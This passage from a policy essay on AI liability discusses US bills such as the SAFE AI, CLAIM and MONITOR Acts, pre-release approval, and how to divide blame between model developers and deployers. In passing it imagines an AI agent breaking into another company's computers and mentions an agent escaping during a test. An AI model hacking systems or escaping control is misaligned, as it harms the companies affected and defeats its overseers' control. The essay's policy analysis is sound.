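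Several proposals in the US Congress would go further, including the SAFE AI Act, one of three serious bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Act's liability clause seems to depend on what a model did rather than on how carefully its developer tested it. If so, a developer whose agent broke into another company's computers might have to pay despite taking reasonable precautions. The clause would be less useful when a criminal deliberately used a model for an attack, since courts might not consider the attack an unintended action by the model.

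A separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, the basis of a negligence claim, but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

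If Congress required approval before a release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, companies might ask for protection from lawsuits over approved models. Makers of medical devices already have some protection under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, which largely exempted devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from claims under state law. The number of lawsuits over those devices then fell. Such protection is reasonable if the regulator understands the product better than a jury would. But regulators might approve an AI model without understanding its most important risk, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX. Lawsuits would then be one of the few remaining ways to hold the developer to account.

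### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

A hospital that uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions is a deployer, while the company that trained the model is its developer. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, either one might have been able to prevent the error.

The best argument for holding developers liable is that they have the most control over a model's behaviour. A developer can correct a fault once and protect every customer, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to find and work around it. Developers also tend to have more money to compensate victims. And when an agent escapes during a test, as in the Hugging Face attack, there is no deployer to share liability.

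The industry argues that duties should be divided because developers cannot know everything their customers will do. A bank decides whether an agent may transfer money without a person's approval, and a hospital decides whether a nurse checks the chatbot's answers. If developers had to pay for every mistake, their customers would have less reason to take these precautions. Developers might also withdraw from medicine and other risky fields, as the plastics suppliers did.

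Supporters of developer liability can reply that courts already know how to divide blame and could reduce what the developer pays when a deployer has removed a safeguard or ignored a warning. Dividing duties by contract is less attractive, because a large developer can write terms that make a small start-up responsible for everything. If the start-up then goes bankrupt, the victims bear the loss.

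Companies could answer that a defence in court helps them little if the case takes seven years. A developer might refuse a customer rather than spend that long proving the customer was careless. Clear duties set in advance would make the risk easier to predict and insure, but they would become outdated as models changed.

A compromise would be to make the deployer pay first for harm it could have prevented, and the developer pay whatever the deployer cannot. If a start-up with $5 million deployed a model carelessly and caused $50 million of harm, the developer would pay the other $45 million. Developers would then have a reason to check what their customers planned to do, especially before giving them access to a model's most dangerous abilities. Galasso and Luo cite theoretical work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which found that a similar rule for manufacturers and their customers can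 be best under some conditions.

They would also have reason to prefer large customers, who could pay damages for their own mistakes. A hospital chain might get access to a new model while a start-up with a better medical product did not. Requiring deployers in risky fields to carry insurance would reduce large customers' advantage, if the start-ups could afford the premiums.
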